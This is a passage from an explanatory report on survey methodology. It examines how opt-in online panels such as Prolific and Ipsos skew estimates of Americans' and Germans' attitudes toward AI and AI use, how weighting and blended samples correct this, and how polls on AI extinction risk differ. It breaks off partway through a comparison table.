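Adding chatbot use to the weighting corrects the figure. The pollster multiplies each user's weight by 50/70 and each non-user's by 50/30, so each group counts for half of the sample and the estimate becomes 50%.

Weighting by chatbot use works only if chatbot users in the panel have the same opinions as users outside it, and likewise for non-users. That could easily be false, because panel members who never use a chatbot are probably more comfortable with technology than non-users in general. If only 50% of the panel's non-users worry, instead of 60%, the unweighted figure is 43%, and weighting raises it only to 45%.

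The pollster also needs an accurate, current figure for chatbot use among the public, which the census doesn't provide. With an outdated figure of 35%, the weighted result would be 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 60% = 53%, so the poll would go from 4 points too low to 3 points too high. Real panels also differ from the public in how much their members use AI, by an amount that depends on how the panel recruits.

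Weighting by age and education does not correct any differences within those groups. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) reports that the firm's own online panel still differed from Pew's reference survey on volunteering and party allegiance after demographic weighting.

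### Pew's experiments with weights

Pew's Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested how much weighting can improve real opt-in samples in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*. They checked more than 30,000 interviews, which three vendors had collected in the summer of 2016, against 24 benchmarks. They drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people from these interviews 1,000 times and weighted each sample in 14 ways.

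Mercer and colleagues compared raking with two more elaborate methods. In matching, the analyst builds a model of the population from census and other survey data, draws 1,500 people from it at random, finds the most similar respondent for each, and discards the remaining interviews. In propensity weighting, the analyst estimates how likely a person with given traits is to appear in the opt-in sample, and gives more weight to people who are less likely to appear. They tried all three methods alone and in four combinations. They ran each version once with only basic demographic traits and once with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christian identity added.

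Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 points. Raking on demographic traits reduced it to 7.7 points, and adding the political traits reduced it to 6.3. The best of the elaborate methods reduced it to 6.0, still about 70% of the original error. The choice of traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error after raking from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3.

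The political traits helped most on questions related to politics. For questions about voting and contacting officials, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. The most elaborate combination of methods lowered the error to 19.4 with demographic traits only, and to 10.6 when it also used political traits.

Weighting made the estimates about personal finances worse. The respondents were better educated than the public but also poorer. Raking reduced the share of graduates to its correct level, which gave more influence to people without degrees, who tended to be poorer still. Similarly, if a panel surveyed about AI has too many graduates and too many people out of work, correcting only the share of graduates could increase the influence of people with unusual reasons to worry about jobs.

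Mercer and colleagues had no official figures to check opinions against, but they could see how much adding political traits to the weighting changed the results. Support for the Affordable Care Act fell from 51% to 46%, and the share who saw a lot of discrimination against Black people fell from 58% to 55%. The share who thought the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests stayed at 72%. Adding traits changes an estimate when the opinion is related to them, so weighting by party will barely change the results of a question about AI on which the parties agree.

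Mercer and colleagues suggested that the remaining error came from unidentified differences between panel members and the public. Bogus respondents may also have contributed, since the unweighted share reporting food stamps in their household was 13 points too high.

Newer evidence is a little more encouraging. Von Glasenapp compared German vaccination estimates with and without adjustment weights and found that the weights generally improved accuracy. The estimates could still be far off, though, with a median error of 9.8 points in the younger age group.

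### Adding a random sample

A pollster who can't find an official figure for chatbot use can estimate it from a smaller probability sample. In a calibrated or blended survey, the pollster asks a probability sample and an opt-in sample the same questions at the same time. The pollster then weights the opt-in sample to match the probability sample's figures, and may combine the two samples.

In the invented example, a random sample of 500 people would estimate the share who use chatbots with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Because the share who worry differs by 20 points between users and non-users, weighting to a target that is off by 4.4 points would move the estimated share who worry by only 0.9 points. Weighting would therefore be better than leaving the 4-point error alone, provided the panel's users and non-users resemble those outside it.

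Suppose the pollster combines 500 random interviews with 5,000 opt-in interviews that have a 4-point bias. Pooling all 5,500 equally gives a figure that is 3.6 points too low, which is worse than the typical error of 2.2 points from the random sample alone. The best combination gives the opt-in interviews only 23% of the total weight, though they make up 91% of the sample, and has a typical error of 2.0 points. About 650 random interviews would have the same typical error, so the 5,000 opt-in interviews add as much as 150 random ones. Meng also concludes that small high-quality sources deserve far more weight than their size suggests.

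If weighting by chatbot use first reduced the opt-in bias to 1 point, the best combination would be as accurate as about 2,200 random interviews. But the pollster can estimate the leftover bias only by comparing the two samples, and with 500 random respondents that difference has a margin of error of 4.6 points, too wide to tell a 1-point bias from a 4-point one. In practice, analysts estimate the bias by pooling many questions, which works if the bias on AI questions resembles the bias on the others. The two mixed samples that MacInnis and colleagues tested fell between the opt-in samples and the random online panel in accuracy.

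A parallel random sample can also help find false answers, which weighting can't correct. SSRS, which sells blended surveys, trains a program on the probability sample to learn which combinations of answers are normal, then flags opt-in respondents whose answers the program scores as stranger than those of 99% of the probability sample. In one survey, about 7% of opt-in respondents claimed to receive workers' compensation, Social Security and food stamps, though almost nobody receives all three. Removing the flagged respondents reduced this to about 3%. A program trained only on the opt-in sample reduced it much less, since bogus answers don't look unusual in a sample that contains many of them.

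SSRS acknowledges that even after this cleaning, the opt-in results didn't fully agree with the probability sample. Kennedy warned that adding opt-in interviews might improve estimates for some groups and worsen them for others. Pollsters often buy opt-in interviews to get enough young and Hispanic respondents, so they may be adding the most interviews in the groups whose answers Pew found least reliable.

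## The same AI questions put to two online panels

Weighting can correct a panel only if its members answer like other people with the same traits. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit interested in the moral status of AI, came close to testing this for attitudes toward AI by giving the same questionnaire to 1,099 US adults recruited through Ipsos and partner panels and to 1,510 on Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the weighted samples gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items.

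### The survey since 2021

The questionnaire belongs to a series that asks mainly about sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences of its own. For *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), Ipsos recruited 1,232 adults in late 2021. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they belong in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people ought to consider. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in a paper with the same title, repeated the questions with 1,169 adults in April and May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 9 of 93 measures had changed significantly, including the sense that AI is a threat, which had grown.

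The item most relevant to policy was "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Agreement in the Ipsos samples rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. These percentages exclude respondents who chose "No opinion". If one in five had chosen it, 66% agreement would equal 53% of all respondents.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives 69% for 2023 instead of 62%. The higher figure may come from a supplementary survey the Sentience Institute ran that summer with similar but not always identical questions. If so, the same group of panels produced results 7 points apart within a few months.

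### Who was in each sample

On Prolific, the institute chose the "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Ipsos also aimed to match the census on region, education and income. The table shows the samples before weighting.

| Trait | Census | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 29% | 28% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| Income under $50,000 | 32% | 25% | 58% |
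| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | – | 39% | 51% |
| Not religious | – | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | – | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | – | 19% | 31% |
| No experience with robots or AI | – | 48% | 16% |
| Thinks sentient AI already exists | – | 17% | 11% |

The table has no census figure for degrees because the report's education column adds up to only 78%. On a political scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the Prolific sample averaged 2.83 and the Ipsos sample 3.14.

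The Ipsos sample had too many people with high incomes, perhaps partly because Dynata, one of its sources, recruits through loyalty schemes. Pauketat and colleagues nevertheless describe the sample as closely matching the census on every trait.

Some answers look doubtful in both samples. In the Ipsos sample, 15% said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, as did 32% on Prolific. Even 15% would be tens of millions of Americans. Some people probably counted novels or articles, and others may simply have ticked the box.

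### How the answers differed

Two random samples would differ significantly on about 5% of items by chance, so chance cannot explain 82%. The differences could still be small, however, because samples of over a thousand can detect small ones. On perceived threat, the gap was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The threat score averages responses to three statements about whether AI is a danger to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. Both samples scored above the midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards seeing AI as a threat.

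The gap on the ban was clearer, with 57% support on Prolific and 66% in the Ipsos sample. Chance could produce a difference of up to about 4 points between two random samples. Both surveys showed majority support, but it reached about two-thirds only in the Ipsos sample.

The institute weighted the Ipsos sample on six traits but the Prolific sample on only three: age, sex and ethnicity. Prolific's surplus of graduates and shortage of high earners therefore remained in its figures. Pauketat and colleagues used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to see how much such differences mattered.

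### Splitting the gap in two

The method divides the gap between two averages into a part that the samples' measured traits can account for and a remainder:

gap = (difference in traits × effect of those traits) + remainder

The analyst uses regression to estimate how answers vary with each trait while holding the others constant. The remaining gap between the panels is the difference expected between people who have the same measured traits but belong to different panels.

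A simplified example uses one trait, whether someone has ever talked with an AI. In the surveys, 64% of the Prolific sample had done so, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Suppose that in both samples, people who had talked with an AI scored 0.5 points lower on perceived threat. Prolific's average would then be 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 points below Ipsos's. The actual gap was 0.25 points, so the trait would explain 70% of it, and weighting the samples to match on the trait would remove that part.

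Now suppose instead that people who have talked with an AI feel half a point more threatened. Prolific should then have scored 0.175 points higher than Ipsos, but it scored 0.25 lower. In the decomposition, the trait would explain −70% of the gap, and the remainder would be 170%. A negative percentage means that the samples' traits predict a gap in the opposite direction.

The table gives the results for the six scores on which the samples differed significantly.

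| Score | Ipsos | Prolific | Share of gap explained by measured traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 | −40% |
| Caution about developing sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 8% |
| Support for action on behalf of sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | −111% |
| Concern for how people treat sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | −120% |
| Moral concern for particular kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 4% |
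| Belief that current AI has a mind | 45.6 | 40.6 | −44% |

Differences in the measured traits never explained more than 8% of a gap between the panels, and on four scores they predicted a gap in the opposite direction. Weighting the Prolific sample to match the Ipsos sample on these traits would therefore have widened the gap in perceived threat to roughly 0.35 points, from 0.25.

Familiarity with AI, the most obvious explanation, had mixed effects. Prolific members read and watched more about AI, which accounted for 39% of the gap in perceived threat. But they also had more direct experiences with AI, such as conversations, which contributed −60%, meaning that this difference narrowed the gap. Such large and opposite effects from two closely related traits suggest that the model had trouble separating them, so neither number is very reliable on its own. Pauketat and colleagues conclude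 that researchers could not get Ipsos-like results by adjusting for Prolific members' exposure to AI, or by admitting only those with little exposure.

The remaining difference between the panels comes from factors not in the model. People who join one panel may hold different opinions from people who join the other, or the two groups may differ in how carefully they answer.

### Neither sample was random

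Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample nationally representative and treat Prolific's differences from it as errors. But the Ipsos sample also came from opt-in panels, including Ipsos's own iSay panel, Dynata and Disqo, according to the institute. Ipsos also runs a probability-based panel, KnowledgePanel. It has about 60,000 members, recruited by sampling addresses nationwide, according to Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*. The Ipsos polls on vaccination in the previous section used a probability-based panel, so readers cannot tell from the firm's name alone how it found its respondents.

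The institute uses "representative" to mean that its sample roughly matched the census on six traits. MacInnis and colleagues found that this kind of match did little to predict accuracy on other questions. The two opt-in sources differ by 9 points on support for a ban on sentient AI. Nobody knows how many Americans would really support one, so the true figure could be near either estimate, between them or outside that range.

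The Ipsos sample scored higher on all six measures, which is one reason to doubt its figures. Its members saw AI as more threatening and wanted more caution, but they also showed more concern for AI's welfare and more readily credited it with a mind. People can hold all these views at once, but in 2021 caution about sentient AI was unrelated to moral concern for it. A sample with more people who agree with everything would also score higher on all six measures.

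The formula for bogus respondents gives a rough estimate of how much yes-saying could explain. Suppose Prolific's figures were correct, and 9% of the Ipsos sample were bogus respondents who said yes 80% of the time. The share who think sentient AI already exists would rise from 11% to 17%, matching the difference between the samples. But support for the ban would rise only from 57% to 59%. Reaching the Ipsos figure of 66% would take a bogus share of nearly 40%, which is not credible. Yes-saying could therefore account for the gap on whether sentient AI exists, but not for most of the gap on the ban. AI-assisted answers are probably too rare on Prolific to account for that gap either.

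*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared nine opt-in sources with 13,053 respondents in all. The sources that used demographic quotas came closer to the public, including on attitudes, but their respondents answered less carefully, largely because more of them were on mobile phones. Adding two simple attention checks improved the answers without making the samples less representative. If the Ipsos sample resembles those quota samples, its members may be more typical of Americans than Prolific's but answer less carefully.

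Other opt-in panels also produce different results on AI. EMI, a company that sells samples blended from several panels, compared its suppliers on whether AI's impact on society made people nervous or excited. On one panel, twice as many people were nervous as excited. On another, the share of neutral respondents was at least 10 percentage points higher than on any of the rest. EMI has a commercial reason to publicise such differences, but they fit the institute's result.

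In an earlier study, *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether robots and AI should have each of 11 rights, then put the same questions to 164 people recruited by Qualtrics to match the US population. They found similar attitudes in both groups and inferred that online users' views were close to the general public's. But with 164 people the margin of error is nearly 8 points, so a gap like the one on the ban could easily have gone unnoticed. Qualtrics respondents are also opt-in, so both samples could be unrepresentative and give similar but wrong results.

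### Prolific's side

In a 2023 customer story on Prolific's website, the Sentience Institute's Pauketat praised the platform and said data collection for her studies there had typically finished within 24 hours.

A staff researcher at Prolific responded to the 2024 comparison by discussing the unknown biases that different online samples may have. One of the institute's authors recommended that discussion in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The author called Ipsos "quota-based", estimated that it costs 40% to 50% more than Prolific and takes perhaps twice as long, and declined to call either sample better. The report itself is less cautious, contrasting 57% on Prolific with 66% in "the more representative sample".

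Prolific now also does election polling and describes itself as one of the most accurate pollsters in the 2026 US midterms. Even if that is true, accurate vote forecasts are only weak evidence that a firm's AI figures are accurate.

### Prolific samples compared with Pew

A random sample is a better benchmark than another opt-in panel, and two other research teams have compared their Prolific respondents with Pew's figures on AI.

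*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans what they wanted from chatbots that answer questions about mental health. The participants were recruited on Prolific to match US adults on gender, age and party, and each party's share was within 4 percentage points of its share among US adults. The sample was still far more optimistic about AI than Pew's 2023 sample.

| View of AI | Pew, 2023 | Prolific sample |
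|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 29% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 51% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 19% |

The 33-point gap in the last row is several times larger than the sample's small mismatches on age, gender and party could produce. Some of the gap may come from the task, since people who agree to a long online discussion about chatbots may like AI more than other Prolific members do. Opinion may also have shifted a little between the surveys.

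Konya and colleagues protected their main result from this skew by reporting support for their proposed chatbot goals in the least supportive group as well as overall. Overall support was 96% to 98%. When they divided respondents by religion, party, income, AI use, excitement about AI and other traits, the lowest support in any group was 92%. An average can't fall below its lowest part, so a sample with the correct share of worried people would still have shown at least 92% support. This reasoning assumes that worried people on Prolific think like worried people elsewhere, and it works only for near-unanimous opinions. If 40% of one group and 80% of another supported a policy, the overall figure would depend heavily on how many of each the pollster recruited.

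The other team's respondents were much more familiar with generative AI than US adults overall. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in August 2025 through Prolific's representative option. Of these, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey, and 93% had used at least one generative AI tool.

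Most respondents who used no generative AI tools had a negative opinion of the technology's impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive. With so few non-users in the sample, the overall results were bound to look favourable. Weighting the sample so that 34% had used ChatGPT, as in Pew's survey, would have required counting each person who had never used it about 11 times as heavily as each person who had. The 960 respondents would then have been about as informative as 310 with equal weights.

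Li and colleagues suggest that their recruitment notice was partly to blame. Its title, "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", may have attracted people who already used the technology. They left failures and harms out of the notice to avoid attracting people with bad experiences, but the title still named the subject. They did not test the title's effect, which would have required also posting the survey under a neutral title.

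The sample probably had so many ChatGPT users mainly because Prolific has far more of them to begin with, rather than because of the title. If Prolific members had used ChatGPT at the same rate as Pew's respondents, users would have had to be about 11 times as likely as non-users to take the survey to make up 85% of the sample. In a separate survey that Sehgal and colleagues cite, about 63% of Prolific members used ChatGPT every week. If 75% had used it at some point, users would have needed to be only about twice as likely to respond.

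A notice that names AI could skew the sample more on a panel whose members use it less. If 34% of members used AI and were twice as likely as the others to respond, they would make up 51% of the sample. Panels that send people to surveys through a router can avoid some of this problem, because members often don't know the topic in advance.

### Which way the figures lean

These comparisons all suggest that people in Prolific samples worry less about AI than the public does. The Pew comparison is stronger evidence because it uses a random sample, but it covers only general excitement and concern. The institute's results show the same pattern for perceived threat and views on bans, but only relative to another opt-in source.

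Low worry on Prolific is therefore weak evidence that the public is calm. But if most of a sample full of AI users say they see a serious risk, the public probably does too. This inference is less safe for questions that depend on beliefs about what AI can do. Prolific members were less likely than the Ipsos sample to think that sentient AI already exists, but more likely to think it is possible (41% to 35%). Opinions that depend on taking a future technology seriously might be more common on Prolific than among the public.

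Experiments on such samples are more reliable than percentages estimated from them, but Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades Prolific members might not persuade a public that is more religious and eats more meat. The nine-source study is somewhat reassuring because weighting could recover a message's average effect from opt-in samples. But weighting could not recover how the effect varied between groups, which campaigners often want to know.

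Changing panels between surveys can create a false trend. In the Ipsos samples, support for banning sentient AI rose by 8 points between 2021 and 2024. If the institute had moved the survey to Prolific in 2024, it would have reported 57% support, a fall of 5 points since 2023.

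## AI use and AI attitudes in random and advertisement-recruited samples

The Prolific and Pew samples answered different questionnaires at different times, so recruitment can't be the only reason their results differ. At the end of 2023, GESIS, a German social science institute, asked the same questions about AI at the same time to people it had recruited in two ways. 800 of them came from ALLBUS, a German survey that selects people at random, and had agreed to join a GESIS panel. The other 1,768 had joined the same panel by clicking on advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

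The researchers thought the Meta group might be either more positive or more negative about AI than the public. Social media users may like new technology more, but they may also know more about AI and so be more sceptical of it.

### The average absolute relative bias

GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) measures the gap between the groups with the average absolute relative bias. For each possible answer, the analyst takes the difference between the two groups' shares, ignores its sign, and divides it by the benchmark group's share. The average of these figures is the result:

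average absolute relative bias = (1/K) × Σ |c − b| / b

K is the number of answers, b is the share of the benchmark group who gave a particular answer, and c is the share of the comparison group who gave it. GESIS used the ALLBUS group as the benchmark. The table shows an invented example.

| Answer | Random group | Advertisement group | Difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot regularly | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 100% |
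| Has used one now and then | 35% | 42% | 7 points | 20% |
| Has never used one | 60% | 48% | 12 points | 20% |

The average absolute relative bias is (100% + 20% + 20%)/3, or 47%. Regular use accounts for most of the total, despite having the smallest difference in percentage points, because few people in the random group use a chatbot regularly.

### Larger gaps on use than on opinion

The German groups had an average absolute relative bias of 37% on ChatGPT use. Respondents chose from five answers, ranging from regular use to not knowing what ChatGPT was, and regular users were twice as common in the Meta group. The same measure was 15% for four statements about AI, which said that it makes life better, helps with work, makes mistakes and is easy for companies to misuse. The groups differed most on whether AI makes life better and whether it makes mistakes.

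These figures exaggerate the contrast between use and opinion. Regular use was rare in 2023, and its doubling alone accounts for 20 of the 37 percentage points. The other four answers about ChatGPT have an average relative difference of about 21%, not far above the 15% for opinions.

Chance also inflates both figures, because the measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors can't cancel out. Two random samples of these sizes from the same population would typically show a relative difference of about 3% on a statement that half the public agrees with, and about 7% on one that a fifth agrees with. Chance probably explains some of the 15%, but not most of it. On a statement that half the public agrees with, a relative difference of 15% is 7.5 points, which would matter in a poll.

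The ALLBUS group is an imperfect benchmark. Its members had agreed to an interview and then to join a panel that also collects web-browsing data. Germans who distrust technology were presumably more likely to refuse, so the gap between the Meta group and the public may have been larger than GESIS measured. However, GESIS doesn't mention weighting either group. If the Meta group was younger, for example, weighting by age would have removed part of the gap.

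The data are also three years old, from a period when few people used ChatGPT regularly. The relative difference in regular use has probably shrunk since then, because a group can't have twice the benchmark's share of regular users once the benchmark's share exceeds half.

### Why American estimates of AI use differ

No US study seems to have asked a random sample and an opt-in sample the same questions about AI use at the same time, so readers have to compare surveys that also differ in their questions, dates and age ranges.

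The best-known opt-in estimate of generative AI use comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 through Qualtrics, whose panel has about 15 million members. They copied many of their questions from the Current Population Survey, the official US labour force survey, and weighted their sample to match it on demographics, employment and occupation. The weighted sample also closely matched official earnings figures.

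Bick and colleagues' sample still showed signs of selection. Before weighting, 8.7% of it was unemployed, compared with 3.4% in the official survey. In a later appendix, they report that, among the graduates, degrees in computing, mathematics and statistics were the most over-represented compared with census data. People with these degrees may well use AI more than other graduates.

The random-sample estimates come from Pew and from NORC's AmeriSpeak panel. For *How are Americans using AI?*, Brookings, a Washington policy institute, surveyed 1,163 AmeriSpeak members.

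| Source | Date | Ages | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | August 2024 | 18 and over | Has ever used a chatbot | 33% |
| Bick and colleagues, first version | August 2024 | 18–64 | Uses generative AI | 39% |
| Bick and colleagues, revised | August 2024 | 18–64 | Uses generative AI | 45% |
| Brookings, on AmeriSpeak | June 2025 | 18 and over | Uses generative AI for at least one personal purpose | 57% |
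| Yan, on AmeriSpeak | Published July 2025 | Adults | Uses AI for personal activities | 49% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 18 and over | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% |

Age explains most of the gap between the two original figures for August 2024. Pew's sample included people aged 65 and over, who seldom use chatbots. Bick and colleagues estimated that an earlier Pew figure for ChatGPT, 23% of all adults, corresponded to about 27% of people aged 18 to 64. Adjusting Pew's 33% by the same ratio gives 39%, nearly the same as the first opt-in estimate.

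Question order accounts for the revision from 39% to 45%. Bick and colleagues originally asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said yes whether they used it. In August 2025 they randomly assigned respondents to this order or to a version that asked about use first and offered "have not heard of it" as a reason for not using it. In the original order, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the new one. Use among those who had heard of it was about the same. Multiplying the original estimate of 39.4% by 88.4/79.6 gives 43.8%, close to the 44.6% they reached with a fuller adjustment.

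The researchers suspect that some people denied having heard of generative AI because they expected fewer questions if they did. The same wish for easy money may explain false yes answers about benefits, so it can push answers in either direction.

Pew also asked its 2024 question only of people who had heard of chatbots, so the fairer comparison is with the economists' first figure. On that comparison, an opt-in sample with detailed weights came within about a point of a random one. Part of that agreement may be luck, because differences in wording could have offset each other. "Generative AI" covers more than chatbots, which would raise the opt-in figure, while "ever used" includes people who tried a chatbot once, which would raise Pew's.

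The results are similar for ChatGPT alone. About 32% of the economists' respondents used it in the second half of 2024. Pew's age-adjusted figures are 27% for early 2024 and 40% for early 2025, which suggests about 35% for the same period. A second commercial panel, surveyed in December 2024, gave 34%, though the two panels could easily share a bias because both are opt-in.

The wording of the question can matter more than the sample. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) got very different figures for AI use from the same 5,119 members of its panel, depending on how it defined use: 44% used ChatGPT, 49% used a chatbot of some kind, 60% read AI summaries in search results, and 66% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a week.

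The two AmeriSpeak surveys differ by 8 points on personal use, even though NORC recruited both samples in the same way. The order is reversed for use at work, which was 42% of workers in Yan's figures and 27% to 29% in the Brookings survey. Different dates and chance may explain some of this, but differences in the questions probably explain more. Brookings also cites a Gallup study in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that such products used AI.

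The effect of time is harder to isolate. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% in 18 months, or nearly a point a month. Over that period, however, Pew also changed "have you ever used" to "do you ever use" and began putting the question to all respondents. If the old question missed as many users as the economists' did, the 2024 figure should have been about 37%, and the rise was about 12 points rather than 16.

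After these adjustments, the American figures can be explained without a large difference between random and opt-in samples, though a difference of several points could go undetected. The result can't be generalized to every opt-in panel, since 85% of one Prolific sample had used ChatGPT. A pollster who weights by AI use should ask about it in the same words as the survey that supplied the target figure.

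### How worry differs between users and non-users

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 members of Pew's panel how often they interacted with AI and how they felt about its growing use in daily life.

| How often they interact with AI | Share of adults | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
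|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day or more | 31% | 42% | 41% | 16% |
| Between several times a week and once a day | 32% | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Less often | 38% | 62% | 34% | 4% |

The biggest difference is between people who seldom interact with AI and everyone else. If 62% of a panel came from the top row instead of the correct 31%, and the other two groups shrank in proportion, the share who are more concerned than excited would fall by about 4 points, from just over 50% to just under 47%. Even a panel with nobody from the bottom row would give about 44%, 7 points too low.

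This is why a sample can be badly wrong about technology use but only moderately wrong about opinion, as in Germany. The two groups' views overlap so much that a 31-point error in the sample's makeup becomes a 4-point error in the result. Overall concern has barely changed since then, at 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), so these calculations are probably still a fair guide.

Frequent AI use can't explain all the error in opt-in samples. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 33 points lower in Konya and colleagues' Prolific sample than in Pew's 2023 survey. If the pattern in the table was similar in 2023, a shortage of people who seldom use AI could account for only about 7 of those points. Most of the gap must have come from other differences, such as Prolific members liking AI more than other people who use it just as often.

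Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, but they are also more likely to expect AI to harm society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect, although another 21% were unsure. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern has kept rising. If a panel has too many AI users and the extra users are mainly young, it could look more worried than the public, and weighting by age would help. If the extra users are enthusiasts of all ages, the panel could look less worried than the public, and weighting by age would not help.

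People who have heard a lot about AI are about as pessimistic as those who have heard a little. Gottfried and colleagues found that 39% of those who had heard a lot expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive effect (20% to 13%) and less likely to be unsure (8% to 16%). An opt-in sample of people who follow technology news might therefore get the share of pessimists about right but overstate the share of optimists and understate the share who are unsure.

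On questions about risk, the bias may even run in the opposite direction. In the 2025 survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew broke this figure down by education instead of AI use. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 61% rated the risks as high, compared with 51% of those with a high school education or less, 17% of whom were unsure. The postgraduates were also more than twice as likely to interact with AI several times a day (46% to 20%). A sample with too many educated, frequent users could therefore understate general concern about AI and overstate the share who rate its risks as high.

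Most people who rated the risks as high were probably not thinking of a catastrophe. When Pew asked them to explain in their own words, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships. Another 17% of this group, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI, though others may share that fear without mentioning it.

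## Polls on whether AI could end humanity

Pollsters who ask Americans directly whether AI could end humanity have reported figures from 4% to 73%. In April 2023, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In September 2026, 73% said they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. Opinion changed in between, but the 2023 figures alone ranged from 4% to 61%.

News coverage often hides how much a poll's result depends on its question. In September 2026, Politico published a poll by Public First, a London research firm, about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of adults called this "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*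 (2026) presented the total as a measure of fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented it as terror. But the poll asked how large the risk was. Someone who put the chance at 5% could reasonably choose "moderate" without being afraid, and excluding that answer lowers the total to 37%.

### How the pollsters found their respondents

In April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked its opt-in panel about human extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit think tank, repeated some of YouGov's questions that month with 2,444 adults on Prolific. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the results and summarises YouGov's. In June, Elsey and Moss surveyed another 2,407 Prolific members for *US public perception of CAIS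 statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Elsey and Moss corrected their samples with multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education, income, party and state, predicts the answer of each type of person, and averages the predictions according to how common each type is in the population. Like raking, it can't correct for differences between Prolific members and other people with the same traits. Elsey and Moss's June invitation did avoid a common mistake by describing "a survey about current attitudes", so an interest in AI could not have drawn people in.

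Other pollsters used the telephone. Monmouth University called random numbers in January 2023 and interviewed 805 adults. The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For its national poll in May 2026, Quinnipiac had live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers and speak to 1,316 adults in English or Spanish. It did the same with registered voters in July, and presumably again in September. Dynata helped Quinnipiac collect the data, but these respondents did not come from Dynata's opt-in panel.

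Pollsters' descriptions of their own samples can mislead. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter on AI. The firm reached them through text messages and a panel, and describes them all as "randomly selected". But the panel's members are volunteers, so choosing among them at random does not produce a random sample of the public.

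Bryson Gillette and Public First both report a margin of error of 2.2 points, the result of the usual formula for a simple random sample of about 2,000. CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults for a poll on AI in May 2026, the same number as Public First, but reported a margin of 2.7 points, presumably because they allowed for the effect of weighting.

### The figures side by side

The table lists polls since 2023 on extinction or human survival. It includes a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that used online panels and a 2026 survey of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Jain (2026) describes the Argument survey in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

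| Poll | Date | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | January 2023 | Random telephone, 805 | Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 55% |
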